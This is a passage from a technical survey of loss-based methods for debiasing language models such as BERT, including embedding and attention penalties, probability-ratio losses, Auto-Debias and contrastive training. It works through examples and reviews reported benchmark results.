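The form of the penalty may be one reason that random words did so much. Take a network with only two dimensions, and let the attribute words have the averages he = (3, 1) and she = (3, −1). The second coordinate distinguishes them. The first is what they share, such as being pronouns that refer to a person. Let the hidden state of "nurse" be (2, −0.5), so that it leans towards "she". Then

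- he · nurse = 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, and its square is 30.25
- she · nurse = 6 + 0.5 = 6.5, and its square is 42.25

The penalty is 72.5. If training removed the gender from "nurse", leaving (2, 0), the penalty would fall only to 72. If training removed everything that "nurse" shares with the two pronouns and kept the gender, leaving (0, −0.5), the penalty would fall to 0.5.

This holds in general. Write m for the midpoint of the two attribute vectors and g for half their difference, so that he = m + g and she = m − g. For any target vector t,

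(he · t)² + (she · t)² = 2(m · t)² + 2(g · t)²

Only the last part concerns gender. In the example, the first gradient step changes the shared coordinate 36 times as much as the gendered one. Real hidden states probably have the same problem. Ethayarajh found that they lie in a narrow cone, so any two of them share a large component. A penalty on the dot products of random words would mostly reduce that same component.

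Shrinking the shared part can increase bias as SEAT measures it. If training moves "nurse" from (2, −0.5) to (0.5, −0.5), the penalty drops from 72.5 to 5. But the amount by which the cosine of "nurse" with "she" exceeds its cosine with "he" grows from 0.15 to 0.45, because gender makes up more of the remaining vector. A similar effect could explain why SEAT-6 rose in some versions of BERT.

The same ambiguity affects one of the paper's plots. Kaneko and Bollegala plotted how similar each stereotyped word is to the average feminine vector and to the average masculine one, on scales where 1 means as similar as a gendered word. Before debiasing, most words lay close to 1, which they took to mean that the words were highly gendered. But a score near 1 on both scales reflects what a word shares with all gendered words, and the word need not lean towards either group. After debiasing, ALBERT's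 words clustered around 0, which the paper describes as overcorrection, while RoBERTa's spread from 0 to about 1.

### Penalising only the difference

Penalising only the component along the difference between the groups avoids the problem. In the example, he − she = (0, 2), which gives the gender direction (0, 1). The component of "nurse" along this direction is −0.5, so the squared penalty is 0.25. The penalty reaches zero at (2, 0), which leaves the shared coordinate unchanged.

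Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, had already used such a loss, on an older kind of model. Theirs was a three-layer recurrent network that they trained from scratch to predict the next word, and they penalised its table of input embeddings, not its hidden states. For each pair such as "man" and "woman" they took half the difference between the two vectors, and a singular value decomposition (a close relative of principal component analysis) then gave the main directions of these differences. They kept enough directions to account for half of the variation. With these directions as the columns of B and the embeddings of the neutral words as the rows of N, the debiasing term is

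λ‖NB‖²

which is the sum of the squared gender components of all the neutral words. The embeddings change as the model trains, so they recomputed N and B at every step.

To measure the effect, Bordia and Bowman generated a million words with each model and measured how often each word w occurred within ten words of a female word (f) and of a male word (m). The word's bias score, log(P(w|f)/P(w|m)), compares the two rates, and a score of 0 is neutral. They averaged the absolute scores and also reported perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

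| Training text | λ | Average absolute bias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0 | 0.74 | 62.56 |
| Penn Treebank | 0.01 | 0.63 | 62.83 |
| Penn Treebank | 1 | 0.84 | 62.63 |
| WikiText-2 | 0 | 0.70 | 67.67 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 67.78 |
| WikiText-2 | 1 | 0.74 | 69.56 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0 | 0.51 | 118.01 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.5 | 0.34 | 116.19 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 1 | 0.62 | 120.55 |

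The middle row for each text shows the λ with the lowest bias. At that setting, the penalty removed between an eighth and a third of the measured bias while barely increasing perplexity. With λ = 1, all three models were more biased than with no penalty. Bordia and Bowman attribute this to instability in training.

A second way of counting, which covers the whole text and gives a gendered word less weight the further it is from the word being measured, gives less favourable results. On WikiText-2 the average bias again fell, from 3.48 to 1.88 at λ = 0.01. On the other two texts it rose at every λ tested, for example from 0.43 to 0.79 on CNN/Daily Mail at λ = 0.5. Bordia and Bowman put more trust in a third measure, the slope of a line that predicts a word's bias in the generated text from its bias in the training text. With the ten-word window, the slope on CNN/Daily Mail fell from 0.22 to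 0.14 at λ = 0.5, so the model was reproducing less of the bias in its training text.

The penalty also did not prevent the rest of the network from learning gender associations, as Bordia and Bowman acknowledge. When they penalised the input and output embeddings together, perplexity rose much more than when they penalised either alone.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Never Too Late to Learn*, aimed a similar penalty at coreference resolution. They averaged the differences between paired words such as "brother" and "sister" to get a single direction g, and penalised each stereotyped occupation word w by the absolute size of its component:

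Σ_w |g · w| / ‖g‖

The slope of the squared component shrinks as the component shrinks, from 1 at 0.5 to 0.1 at 0.05, so even a weak preservation term can stop the correction before it is complete, whereas the absolute value keeps a slope of 1 down to zero. Like projection, both versions miss any gender information outside the chosen directions.

*ADEPT* (2022) compares groups without choosing a direction. For each attribute word, it converts the distances to all the neutral words into a probability distribution, with higher probabilities for nearer words. The debiasing term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such distributions, which measures how much they differ. If "he" has probabilities of 0.3 for "nurse" and 0.7 for "engineer", and "she" has 0.7 and 0.3, the term equals 0.08. It is zero whenever the two distributions match, however close both pronouns are to the neutral words.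 A preservation term keeps the words' distances from one another close to those in the original model.

*ADEPT* also freezes BERT's own parameters and trains only a set of extra vectors, called a prompt, that it places in front of the input. This takes less computation and storage, and removing the prompt restores the original model. The paper reports competitive scores on bias benchmarks and some improvement on other language tasks.

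### Equalising attention

Attention is the step that carries information about gender from one word to another, so some researchers apply the penalty there. The attention weight α_ij sets how much of token j's vector goes into the new vector for token i. In 2022, Gaci and colleagues proposed a loss that makes each word attend equally to words for different groups.

The method appends one word for each group to a sentence, for example "he" and "she" after a sentence about a doctor. For each word in the original sentence, the debiasing term takes the difference between its attention to the first group word and its attention to each of the others. It squares these differences and adds them up over all words, layers and attention heads (the attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel). If "doctor" gives "he" a weight of 0.12 and "she" a weight of 0.04 in one head, this adds 0.08² = 0.0064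 to the term. If both weights are 0.08, it adds nothing. Because the term compares every group with the first, it works for any number of groups, such as a list of religions.

The preservation term is the squared difference between the model's attention weights and those of an untouched copy. It covers only attention among the sentence's own words, so the model should still process the sentence as it did before.

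The loss controls how much attention each word gets, but not the vector it contributes, so two group words with equal weights still contribute different vectors to "doctor". "Doctor" may also carry a gender association in its own static embedding, which changing the attention to "he" and "she" would not remove. The approach is most promising if much of a model's bias is in its attention, and Jeoung and Diesner reported evidence for this in 2022.

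### Spreading attention without a word list

All the losses so far need lists of group words, and a list can leave out a group. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, proposed a penalty that needs none. They were working on hate speech. If the word "gay" appears in the training data mostly in abusive posts, a classifier can learn to flag any post that contains it. The remedy is to make the model take more of the sentence into account. They measure this by the entropy of a token's attention weights:

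H_i = −Σ_j α_ij log α_ij

In a ten-token sentence, a token that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30. A token that gives 0.91 to one position and 0.01 to each of the other nine has an entropy of 0.50. Entropy-based attention regularization, or EAR, adds the entropy of every layer to the classification loss with a minus sign:

loss = classification loss − λ Σ_ℓ H^ℓ

H^ℓ pools the entropies of the tokens in layer ℓ. Lowering this loss raises the entropy, while the classification loss keeps attention from becoming completely uniform. On three hate-speech datasets in English and Italian, BERT with EAR matched or exceeded the best earlier methods, both in classification and on measures of bias. Attanasio and colleagues also use entropy to find the tokens most likely to cause bias, by running a trained model over a corpus and collecting the tokens with the lowest entropy.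 A developer therefore gets a list of suspect words after training instead of having to supply one beforehand.

*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), a Python package of debiasing methods, still includes EAR as one of two added loss terms. The other term pulls together the embeddings of paired words such as "he" and "she". In the example above, it would bring the two vectors to the same point, removing gender from words that are supposed to have it.

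More even attention may not always be better. In *Should We Attend More or Less?*, Zayed and colleagues (2023) change a trained model's attention entropy by multiplying its attention scores by a number β before converting them into weights. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ordinary weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 0.5 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and with β = 2 they become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The method can therefore sharpen or flatten attention, whereas EAR can only flatten it. It involves no retraining, so it falls outside in-processing.

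### More dropout

Dropout changes the training without adding a term to the loss. At each step, it sets a random share of the numbers the network computes to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Developers normally use it to keep a large model from memorising its training data. Webster and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, reasoned that it would also interrupt the attention mechanism, which reinforces associations between the words in a sentence. They took the public version of BERT, raised the dropout rates for its attention weights and hidden states, and trained it on Wikipedia for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original training.

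A small calculation shows how this resembles EAR. Suppose a prediction depends on contributions c_j from several tokens, and dropout removes each with probability p. The remaining ones are scaled up by 1/(1 − p), so the average total stays the same, but its variance is

p/(1 − p) × Σ_j c_j²

With p = 0.1, a contribution of 1 from a single token has a variance of 0.11. Ten contributions of 0.1 together have a variance of 0.011. Noise in a prediction usually raises the loss, so training favours predictions that draw on many tokens.

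Neither dropout nor EAR distinguishes stereotypes from facts. When a text introduces a doctor as somebody's mother, the model has to infer "her" from the single word "mother", and both methods discourage relying on that word just as they discourage relying on "doctor". They help only if stereotypes depend more on isolated cues than legitimate inferences do, or if the ordinary training loss is strong enough to preserve the legitimate inferences.

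BERT became less biased on Webster and colleagues' measures with more dropout. Its completions of sentences about people depended less on gender, and so did its decisions about coreference and sentence similarity. Webster and colleagues then restored dropout, at a rate of 0.05, in ALBERT, which its developers had released with dropout set to zero. On one measure, which counts completions that depend on gendered terms, ALBERT had no bias to remove, scoring 0.0 originally, 0.4 with dropout and 0.1 with counterfactual data augmentation. They nevertheless conclude that developers should not switch dropout off, because standard accuracy tests may not reveal the unintended correlations that dropout guards against.

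## How can the loss equalise the words a model predicts?

A loss can also act directly on a model's word predictions, which penalties on hidden states and attention change only indirectly. For the blank in "The doctor presented ____ research at the conference", such a loss would compare the probabilities of "his" and "her" and increase with the gap between them. The researcher then does not need to find a gender direction or choose a layer, because each training step adjusts whichever parameters produced the gap.

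### A penalty on the ratio of two probabilities

Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, added such a term to a model that predicts the next word. At position t in the text, the debiasing term is

L_B(t) = (1/G) Σ_i |log(P_t(f_i) / P_t(m_i))|

Here f_i and m_i are the female and male words in pair i, such as "she" and "he", and G is the number of pairs (223 in the paper's list). The full loss is the ordinary next-word loss plus λL_B. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.08 and "she" 0.02, the ratio is 4 and the pair contributes log 4 = 1.386. If both have a probability of 0.05, the pair contributes nothing. The term compares words only within a pair, so it doesn't disturb the relative probabilities of "congressman" and "actor".

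The term depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 also contribute 1.386, and the contribution is zero if both words have a probability of one in a million. A model that almost never predicted a gendered word could therefore reduce the term to zero, so the next-word loss has to stay in the total. When the next word in the text is "she", that loss is 3.0 if the model gave "she" a probability of 0.05, and 13.8 if it gave one in a million.

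The term also applies regardless of context. Suppose there is only one pair, the next word is always "he" or "she", and "he" follows a sentence about a doctor 80 per cent of the time. The combined loss is then smallest when the model gives "he" a probability of 0.8 − λ, so the two words become equally likely at λ = 0.3. If the text has instead just introduced a woman, and "she" follows 99 per cent of the time, the same λ lowers the best probability for "she" to 0.69. The penalty that removes the stereotype therefore also reduces the model's confidence in a pronoun that the context supports.

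Qian and colleagues leave for future work a context-aware version that would penalise only the biased uses of gendered words. They also note that a word such as "pregnant" is associated with gender but has no counterpart to pair it with.

### What the penalty did to a small model

Qian and colleagues trained a two-layer recurrent network on 8.25 million tokens of Daily Mail articles and had each version generate 10,000 documents. They used these to compute a co-occurrence bias like Bordia and Bowman's, but with raw counts instead of rates. They also measured probabilities directly, with two tests. One compares the probabilities of "man" and "woman" after "The doctor is a". The other compares the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a".

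| Training | Co-occurrence bias | Gendered word after occupation | Occupation after gendered word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.531 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 117.8 |
| Bordia and Bowman's embedding penalty | 0.381 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 114.4 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 0.208 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 118.0 |
| Ratio penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.111 | 9.3 | 118.6 |
| Ratio penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.000 | 1.2 | 120.3 |
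| Ratio penalty, λ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 121.0 |
| Ratio penalty, λ = 0.5, with augmentation | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 118.0 |

(The values for occupations after gendered words are too large to be averages of log ratios, so only their relative sizes mean much.)

The zeros are unsurprising, because the loss minimises almost exactly the quantity being measured. In freely generated text, the ratio penalty did no better than augmenting the training data with gender-swapped copies, though it avoids doubling the data. Augmentation left half of the bias towards gendered words after occupations, even though its training text was perfectly balanced. Combining the two methods gave the lowest bias on every measure and barely raised perplexity.

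The fall from 97.8 to 1.0, which the loss does not target directly, has two possible explanations. The model may have stopped associating occupations with gender, or it may have stopped distinguishing "he" from "she", which would also keep their predicted probabilities equal in every context. Qian and colleagues also compared how far each occupation's input vector lies from the male and the female word of a pair. The difference shrank from 0.528 to 0.002, which fits the second explanation because the same would happen if the two words' vectors had merged.

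Perplexity would rise only slightly if the model lost the ability to predict gender from context. Suppose that three words in a hundred are gendered, and that the model goes from near certainty about their gender to giving both genders equal probability. The loss on each of those words then rises by log 2 = 0.69, the average loss rises by 0.021, and perplexity rises by 2.1 per cent. The actual rise at λ = 1 was 2.7 per cent. A test on sentences that state the person's gender would show whether the model had lost this ability, but Qian and colleagues did not run one.

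### Equalising and declustering in BERT

In *He is very intelligent, she is very beautiful?*, Garimella, Amarnath and colleagues (2021) applied the ratio penalty to BERT. They continued masked language modelling on up to a million sentences and added the penalty to the loss, using 65 word pairs for gender and six for race. Each run took about five hours on one graphics card.

Afterwards, some neutral words still formed clusters. "Delicate", "pink", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay near one another and closer to female words, while "arrogant", "bodyguard" and "entrepreneurs" did the same on the male side. Garimella and colleagues collected the words that lay furthest along the direction from "he" to "she", and those furthest the other way, and added a declustering term:

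λ |log(Σ_a P(a) / Σ_b P(b))|

Here a runs over the female-side words and b over the male-side words. If the female-side words have a total probability of 0.06 at a blank and the male-side words 0.02, the term is log 3 = 1.10. Neither sum contains "he" or "she", so the term can affect associations that the ratio penalty misses. But it applies equally to a blank in a sentence about a hospital ward, where "nurse" should be more likely than "bodyguard" for reasons unrelated to gender.

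The table gives average SEAT effect sizes. Unaltered BERT scored 0.355 for gender and 0.236 for race.

| Training text | Bias | Masked-word loss only | With equalising | With equalising and declustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | gender | 0.352 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
| WikiText-103 | gender | 0.473 | 0.173 | 0.422 |
| Brown corpus | gender | 0.373 | 0.255 | 0.172 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | race | 0.490 | 0.368 | 0.314 |
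| WikiText-103 | race | 0.206 | 0.132 | 0.284 |
| Brown corpus | race | 0.396 | 0.222 | 0.274 |

The runs with the masked-word loss alone show the effect of the extra text. Adding the equalising term improved on them in all six cases. Adding declustering improved the scores further in three cases and worsened them in the other three, and on WikiText it undid most of the improvement for gender. The choice of text mattered as much as the loss. Training on news articles doubled the race score, and neither term brought it back to BERT's original score. Garimella and colleagues chose λ by its effect on a set of SEAT templates, which favours the method on this test.

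The race results depend on doubtful word lists. The six pairs include "slave"/"manager" and "homeless"/"leader". To find stereotyped words for declustering, Garimella and colleagues used the direction from "slave" to "manager", because "Black" and "Caucasian" gave them words that function like "Caucasian". These lists define the group by a stereotype. Garimella and colleagues concede that race has few words that define a group the way "she" and "he" do.

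People judged the debiased model's completions more favourably than SEAT alone would suggest. For "The woman had a job as", BERT's top prediction was "receptionist", while the debiased model's was "manager", the same as its prediction for "the man". In the gender test, American crowdworkers marked 28 per cent of BERT's completions as biased against women, 2 per cent against men and 8 per cent against both. They marked only 4 per cent of the debiased model's completions as more biased than BERT's. For race, they marked 26 per cent of BERT's completions as biased against African Americans, and 6 per cent of the debiased model's as more biased than BERT's. The workers often disagreed, though, with agreement scores of 0.28 for gender and 0.36 for race, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

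### Penalising words in a summary

BERT does not write text by itself, so Garimella and colleagues attached a decoder, a second network that generates a summary word by word from BERT's output. Its loss has an added bias-penalty term:

Σ_w e^(b_w) P(w)

The sum runs over all adjectives and adverbs. The score b_w is the average absolute log ratio of how often w occurs near words for the two groups in the articles. A word that is four times as common near female words as near male ones has b = 1.386 and a weight of 4, and a word used evenly has a weight of 1. Even a neutral adjective therefore costs something, so the term discourages adjectives and adverbs in general. (For race, they used the weight 1 + b_w because the scores were much larger.)

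They measured bias by how unevenly adjectives and adverbs occur near words for different groups, and summary quality by ROUGE-1, the overlap of single words with a human summary.

| Dataset and bias | Measure | Ordinary model | Debiased BERT only | Debiased BERT and decoder penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, gender | bias | 1.902 | 1.833 | 0.991 |
| | ROUGE-1 | 40.74 | 40.15 | 40.03 |
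| XSum, gender | bias | 2.131 | 2.123 | 0.352 |
| | ROUGE-1 | 33.87 | 33.34 | 33.05 |
| XSum, race | bias | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| | ROUGE-1 | 33.87 | 33.34 | 31.12 |

Debiasing the encoder alone barely changed gender bias in the summaries. The decoder still works from a biased article, and a faithful summary keeps some of that bias. The decoder penalty accounted for most of the reduction in bias. It lowered summary quality slightly when applied to gender bias, and more when applied to racial bias on XSum.

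Some of the reduction came from leaving facts out. For an article about women who had fled Islamic State, the ordinary summary reported that women received 40 lashes for breaking the dress code, and the debiased summary did not. Garimella and colleagues count the omission as a benefit because the sentence might offend, but the summary also lost a fact about how the organisation treated women.

### Searching for the prompts that show most bias

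The methods above depend on the sentences in the training text. In *Auto-Debias*, Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) used no such text. They first searched for short prompts that bring out the model's bias, then trained the model on them.

Each prompt is a string of words between a group word and a blank, as in "she … ____". The search needs a number for how differently the model fills the blank after "he" and after "she", and Guo and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as *ADEPT* does. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

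JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/m(v)) + ½ Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/m(v))

Suppose the model gives "engineer" a probability of 0.8 and "nurse" 0.2 after "he", and the reverse after "she". The average is 0.5 for each word. The sum for "he" is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. The sum for "she" is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is 0.193 nats (units of natural logarithm). Two distributions that share no words would give the maximum, log 2 = 0.693.

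The search starts with the 5,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia as one-word prompts. It keeps the 100 with the highest divergence over a list of stereotyped words, extends each with every one of the 5,000 words, keeps the best 100 again, and repeats this until the prompts are five words long. Keeping 100 prompts at each length gives 500 in total. The prompts are not grammatical English (e.g. "former united choice for new"), though some contain telling words such as "professional" and "political".

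In the second step, the prompts stay fixed and training changes BERT's parameters to minimise the same divergence, summed over the pairs of group words and averaged over the prompts. Guo and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, because the search maximises the divergence that training then minimises. The loss has no masked-word term or other term to preserve what the model has learned. Keeping training to one pass over the prompts at a low learning rate limits the damage.

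Averaged over five runs, the SEAT effect size for gender fell from 0.35 to 0.14 in BERT, from 0.28 to 0.18 in ALBERT and from 0.67 to 0.20 in RoBERTa. For race, it fell from 0.23 to 0.18 in BERT and from 0.46 to 0.17 in ALBERT. On the gender part of CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, BERT went from 57.6 to 54.9 and RoBERTa from 55.0 to 49.8, while ALBERT fell past 50, from 56.9 to 47.9. Most GLUE scores did not drop much. The clearest exception was RoBERTa, whose score fell from 0.52 to 0.46 on CoLA, a test of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

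### Later tests of Auto-Debias

Other groups got worse results. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023) reran the published code on BERT and found no improvement on SEAT, where the average effect size rose from 0.621 to 0.671. The StereoSet stereotype score did improve, from 60.3 to 57.3, but the language modelling score fell from 84.2 to 81.8. The GLUE average also fell, from 79.2 to 77.4, though nearly all of that drop came from one very small pronoun task.

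Gandhi and colleagues compared Auto-Debias with their own RobustDebias on StereoSet. They report a stereotype score of 53.2 for Auto-Debias, which is close to the ideal of 50. Its language modelling score was only 63.7, closer to the 50 expected from random choice than to the original BERT's 84. The model therefore looks good on stereotypes even though it often ranked meaningless options above meaningful ones.

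Guo and colleagues had already found that more training steps, prompts and group words could bring SEAT scores very close to zero, but that this worsened language modelling. The loss has no term that preserves the rest of the model's behaviour, so the result depends on when training stops. This may explain why the two later scores differ so much. GLUE can miss the damage because it fine-tunes the model again for each task and does not use the model's original word predictions, whereas StereoSet does.

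The method has also not worked well on larger models. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the generative models Llama 3.1 (eight billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (three billion). The stereotype score for gender rose from 77.3 to 79.7 in one and fell from 82.4 to 80.0 in the other. Language modelling hardly changed. Chatbot training more often uses preference losses, which compare the probabilities of whole answers.

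*General Phrase Debiaser* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the two steps to stereotypes expressed as phrases. Shi and colleagues collected phrases on mathematics, art and science from Wikipedia links, took phrases on careers from earlier work, and computed the divergence over these phrases only. They say Auto-Debias computes it over the whole vocabulary during training, which disturbs unrelated words, although Guo and colleagues describe using a list of stereotyped words. BERT's average SEAT effect size fell from 0.35 to 0.12, and its GLUE scores changed little. But SEAT's gender tests cover the same four topics, and Shi and colleagues selected the Wikipedia phrases using SEAT's own sentence templates, so the training was unusually close to the test.

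### Hiding the words that carry the stereotype

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, restricted which words BERT can attend to during training. When the masked word is a noun such as "engineer", the training blocks attention to gendered words, so the model has to predict the noun without using "he" or "she". When the masked word is gendered, the training blocks attention to such nouns, so the model cannot predict "he" from "engineer".

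The training hides nouns, but not gendered ones such as "mother", so the model can still learn to predict "her" from "mother". The ratio penalty discourages this prediction. The training does hide names such as "Harry", which it treats like any other noun.

Blocking attention stops further training from strengthening the stereotype but does not directly penalise what BERT has already learned. Yarrabelly and colleagues therefore added a term at the positions where the model predicts nouns:

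Σ_i |f(x_i) − f(y_i)|

Here f is the score the model gives a word before converting it into a probability, and x_i and y_i are the male and female words of a pair. This is the ratio penalty in another form, because a word's probability is e^f divided by a total that is the same for every word. The total cancels in the ratio, so log(P(x)/P(y)) = f(x) − f(y).

They proposed two measures, similar to the direct tests Qian and colleagues ran. For the first, they masked the pronoun in a sentence such as "The engineer informed the client that ____ would need more time to complete the project" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". For the second, they masked the occupation and compared its probability when the pronoun was "he" and when it was "she". In both cases, they rescaled the two probabilities to add up to one. With the added term, the rescaled probabilities of "he" and "she" were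 close to 0.5 for most occupations.

Rescaling can hide a collapse in the probabilities of both words. In one variant, Yarrabelly and colleagues trained BERT to predict gender labels, swapping the labels of masked gendered words and labelling neutral words as neutral. The resulting model gave "he" and "she" similar probabilities in "____ is a doctor", but both were very low. They suspect that the training removed the information the model needs to predict a gendered pronoun at all. A bias score did not reveal the problem. On WinoBias sentences in which grammar alone determines what the pronoun refers to, scored by the CrowS-Pairs method, BERT got 60.6 and the version with the added term got 54.0. The collapsed variant got 52.5, slightly closer to the ideal score of 50.

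That version kept BERT's accuracy on sentiment and question-answering inference, but its CoLA score fell from 57.6 to 54.1. Yarrabelly and colleagues attribute the drop to hiding names, which appear in many of CoLA's sentences. But Shi and colleagues hid no names and also lost three points on CoLA with BERT, so equalising word probabilities may itself disturb some grammatical knowledge.

### What equal probabilities assume

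These losses aim at equality in two different places. Lin and colleagues state them as two definitions:

- In demographic-invariant generation, the model continues a text in the same way whichever group the text mentions: P(y | d) ≈ P(y | d′). Auto-Debias trains for this.
- In stereotype-free inference, the model considers each group equally likely when the text contains only a stereotyped cue: P(d | x) ≈ P(d′ | x). The ratio penalty trains for this.

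The two can conflict. By Bayes' rule,

P(he | nurse) / P(she | nurse) = [P(nurse | he) / P(nurse | she)] × [P(he) / P(she)]

If "nurse" is equally likely with either pronoun, the first factor on the right is 1, and the pronouns after "nurse" should appear in the same proportion as they do overall. Qian and colleagues' ordinary model generated 1.4 male words for every female one. At that ratio, "he" would have a probability of about 0.59 after both "nurse" and "engineer". A model with consistent probabilities can meet both definitions only if it mentions men and women equally often.

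A researcher could match real shares instead of aiming at equality by replacing the ratio penalty with |log(P(f)/P(m)) − log r|, where r is the desired ratio and r = 1 means equality. If a fifth of doctors were women, r would be 1/4, and the probabilities of 0.08 for "he" and 0.02 for "she" would incur no penalty.

Matching real frequencies gives better predictions. If 90 per cent of nurses are women, a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 per pronoun, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. But the target then depends on the country and the year. Yarrabelly and colleagues, for instance, took their list of gender-skewed occupations from United States labour statistics. Even if the model's probabilities match real frequencies, the text it produces may not. A program that always picks the more likely word would call every nurse "she" and so be wrong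 about every male nurse.

Many stereotypes have no real-world frequency for a model to match. BERT completed "The Black man is very" with "angry" and "dangerous", and no census could supply the right probability for "dangerous". Equality is the natural target for such words, but a poor one for "beard" and "dress", whose associations with men and women Garimella and colleagues want to preserve. They propose using general knowledge and the judgement of many people to decide which associations a model should keep. In the losses above, that decision is made by choosing the word lists. The ratio penalty doesn't allow this choice, because it applies to "he" and "she" at every position, whatever the neighbouring words are.

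## How do contrastive losses use pairs of sentences?

Unlike losses on word probabilities, which compare two words at one blank, a contrastive loss compares whole sentences. It pulls a sentence's vector towards that of a chosen partner sentence and pushes it away from those of other sentences. For debiasing, the partner is usually the same sentence with the gender swapped, so the encoder learns to give "He is good at playing basketball" and "She is good at playing basketball" similar vectors.

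### Pull and push in one formula

The standard version, InfoNCE, works on a batch of sentence pairs. Let z_i be the vector of sentence i, z_i′ the vector of its partner, and sim the cosine similarity. The loss for sentence i is

L_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z_i, z_j′)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the partners in the batch, including the right one, so the fraction is a probability. It is close to 1 when the right partner is much more similar to the sentence than the others are. The researcher sets the temperature τ, and a lower value exaggerates differences in similarity.

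In a batch of three pairs with τ = 0.1, a "he" sentence might have a similarity of 0.9 with its "she" version, and of 0.5 and 0.3 with the partners of the other two sentences. The exponentials of these similarities divided by τ are 8,103, 148 and 20, so the fraction for the right partner is 0.98 and the loss is 0.021. If the similarity with the right partner were only 0.6, the loss would be 0.349. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would have a loss of log 3 = 1.10, so pushing non-partners apart rules out this degenerate solution, which would be allowed if the loss only pulled partners together.

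Counterfactual pairs make this task easy because the sentences in each pair differ in only a word or two and their vectors tend to be close already. The topic is enough to identify the right partner, so removing gender lowers the loss very little. In the example, raising the pair's similarity from 0.9 to 1 would remove the gender difference completely but lower the loss only from 0.021 to 0.008.

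### A filter on top of BERT

*FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) leaves BERT unchanged and trains a one-layer network, the filter, on its sentence vectors. The training text is the same five collections that Liang and colleagues used for Sent-Debias, and each sentence is paired with a gender-swapped copy. The loss is InfoNCE on the filtered vectors, with a small learned network scoring similarity in place of the cosine. An optional second term reduces the mutual information between the filtered vector and the sentence's gendered words, meaning how much can be learned about one from the other.

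The contrastive loss alone reduced BERT's average SEAT effect size for gender from 0.354 to 0.179, and both terms together reduced it to 0.150. Sent-Debias reduced it to 0.256. Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on three language tasks with the filter frozen. Task scores fell by at most 1.1 points, compared with up to 3.6 for Sent-Debias. The average effect size was lower than ordinary BERT's after each task, but the effect size on a single test could be much higher. After training on sentiment, one test's effect size was 0.377 with the filter and 0.010 without it.

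Cheng and colleagues did not test FairFil's word predictions. He, Xia and colleagues (2022) tested them in *MABEL*, using their own version of FairFil without the mutual-information term. Its StereoSet stereotype score (SS) was 50.93, close to the ideal of 50, but its language modelling score (LMS) was 44.85, lower than random choice would give. BERT's output layer was trained on BERT's own hidden states, and nobody had retrained it on the filter's output, so the stereotype score reflects near-random guessing. *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* reports another run of FairFil, with an SS of 46.44 and an LMS of 48.78. The two runs scored 49.0 and 62.9 on CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet is a poor test of FairFil, which was designed to supply sentence vectors to classifiers.

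### Entailment pairs

He and colleagues' own method, MABEL, takes its pairs from datasets for natural language inference. In each pair, the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). They kept pairs with at least one gendered word and added a copy of each pair with the gender swapped in both sentences. The loss has three terms:

L = 0.95 L_CL + 0.05 L_AL + 0.1 L_MLM

The last term is the ordinary masked-word loss. The contrastive term L_CL pulls each premise towards its own hypothesis and pushes it away from all the other hypotheses in the batch, both original and gender-swapped, including the swapped version of its own hypothesis. For example, it pulls "A man is playing a guitar" towards "A man is making music" and pushes it away from "A woman is making music". In such cases the term preserves gender by pushing the two versions of a concept apart, although He and colleagues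 expected it to bring them closer together.

The alignment term L_AL deals with the stereotype. Write p and h for the vectors of a premise and its hypothesis, and p̂ and ĥ for the gender-swapped versions. The term averages the following quantity over the batch:

(sim(p̂, ĥ) − sim(p, h))²

Suppose the premise is "A woman is taking a patient's blood pressure" and the hypothesis is "A nurse is with a patient". If their similarity is 0.8, but only 0.6 when the premise is about a man, the pair adds 0.04 to the loss. The term is zero when the two similarities match, even if the vectors for the man and the woman are far apart.

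With this loss, BERT's SS for gender fell from 60.28 to 56.92, and its LMS rose slightly, from 84.17 to 84.80. Its score on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs fell from 57.3 to 50.8. Training took less than eight hours on one graphics card. He and colleagues also removed each term in turn and ran Dev and colleagues' inference test, where the ideal neutral probability is 1:

| Training | LMS | SS | Neutral probability |
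|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 84.2 | 60.3 | 0.80 |
| All three terms | 84.6 | 56.2 | 0.92 |
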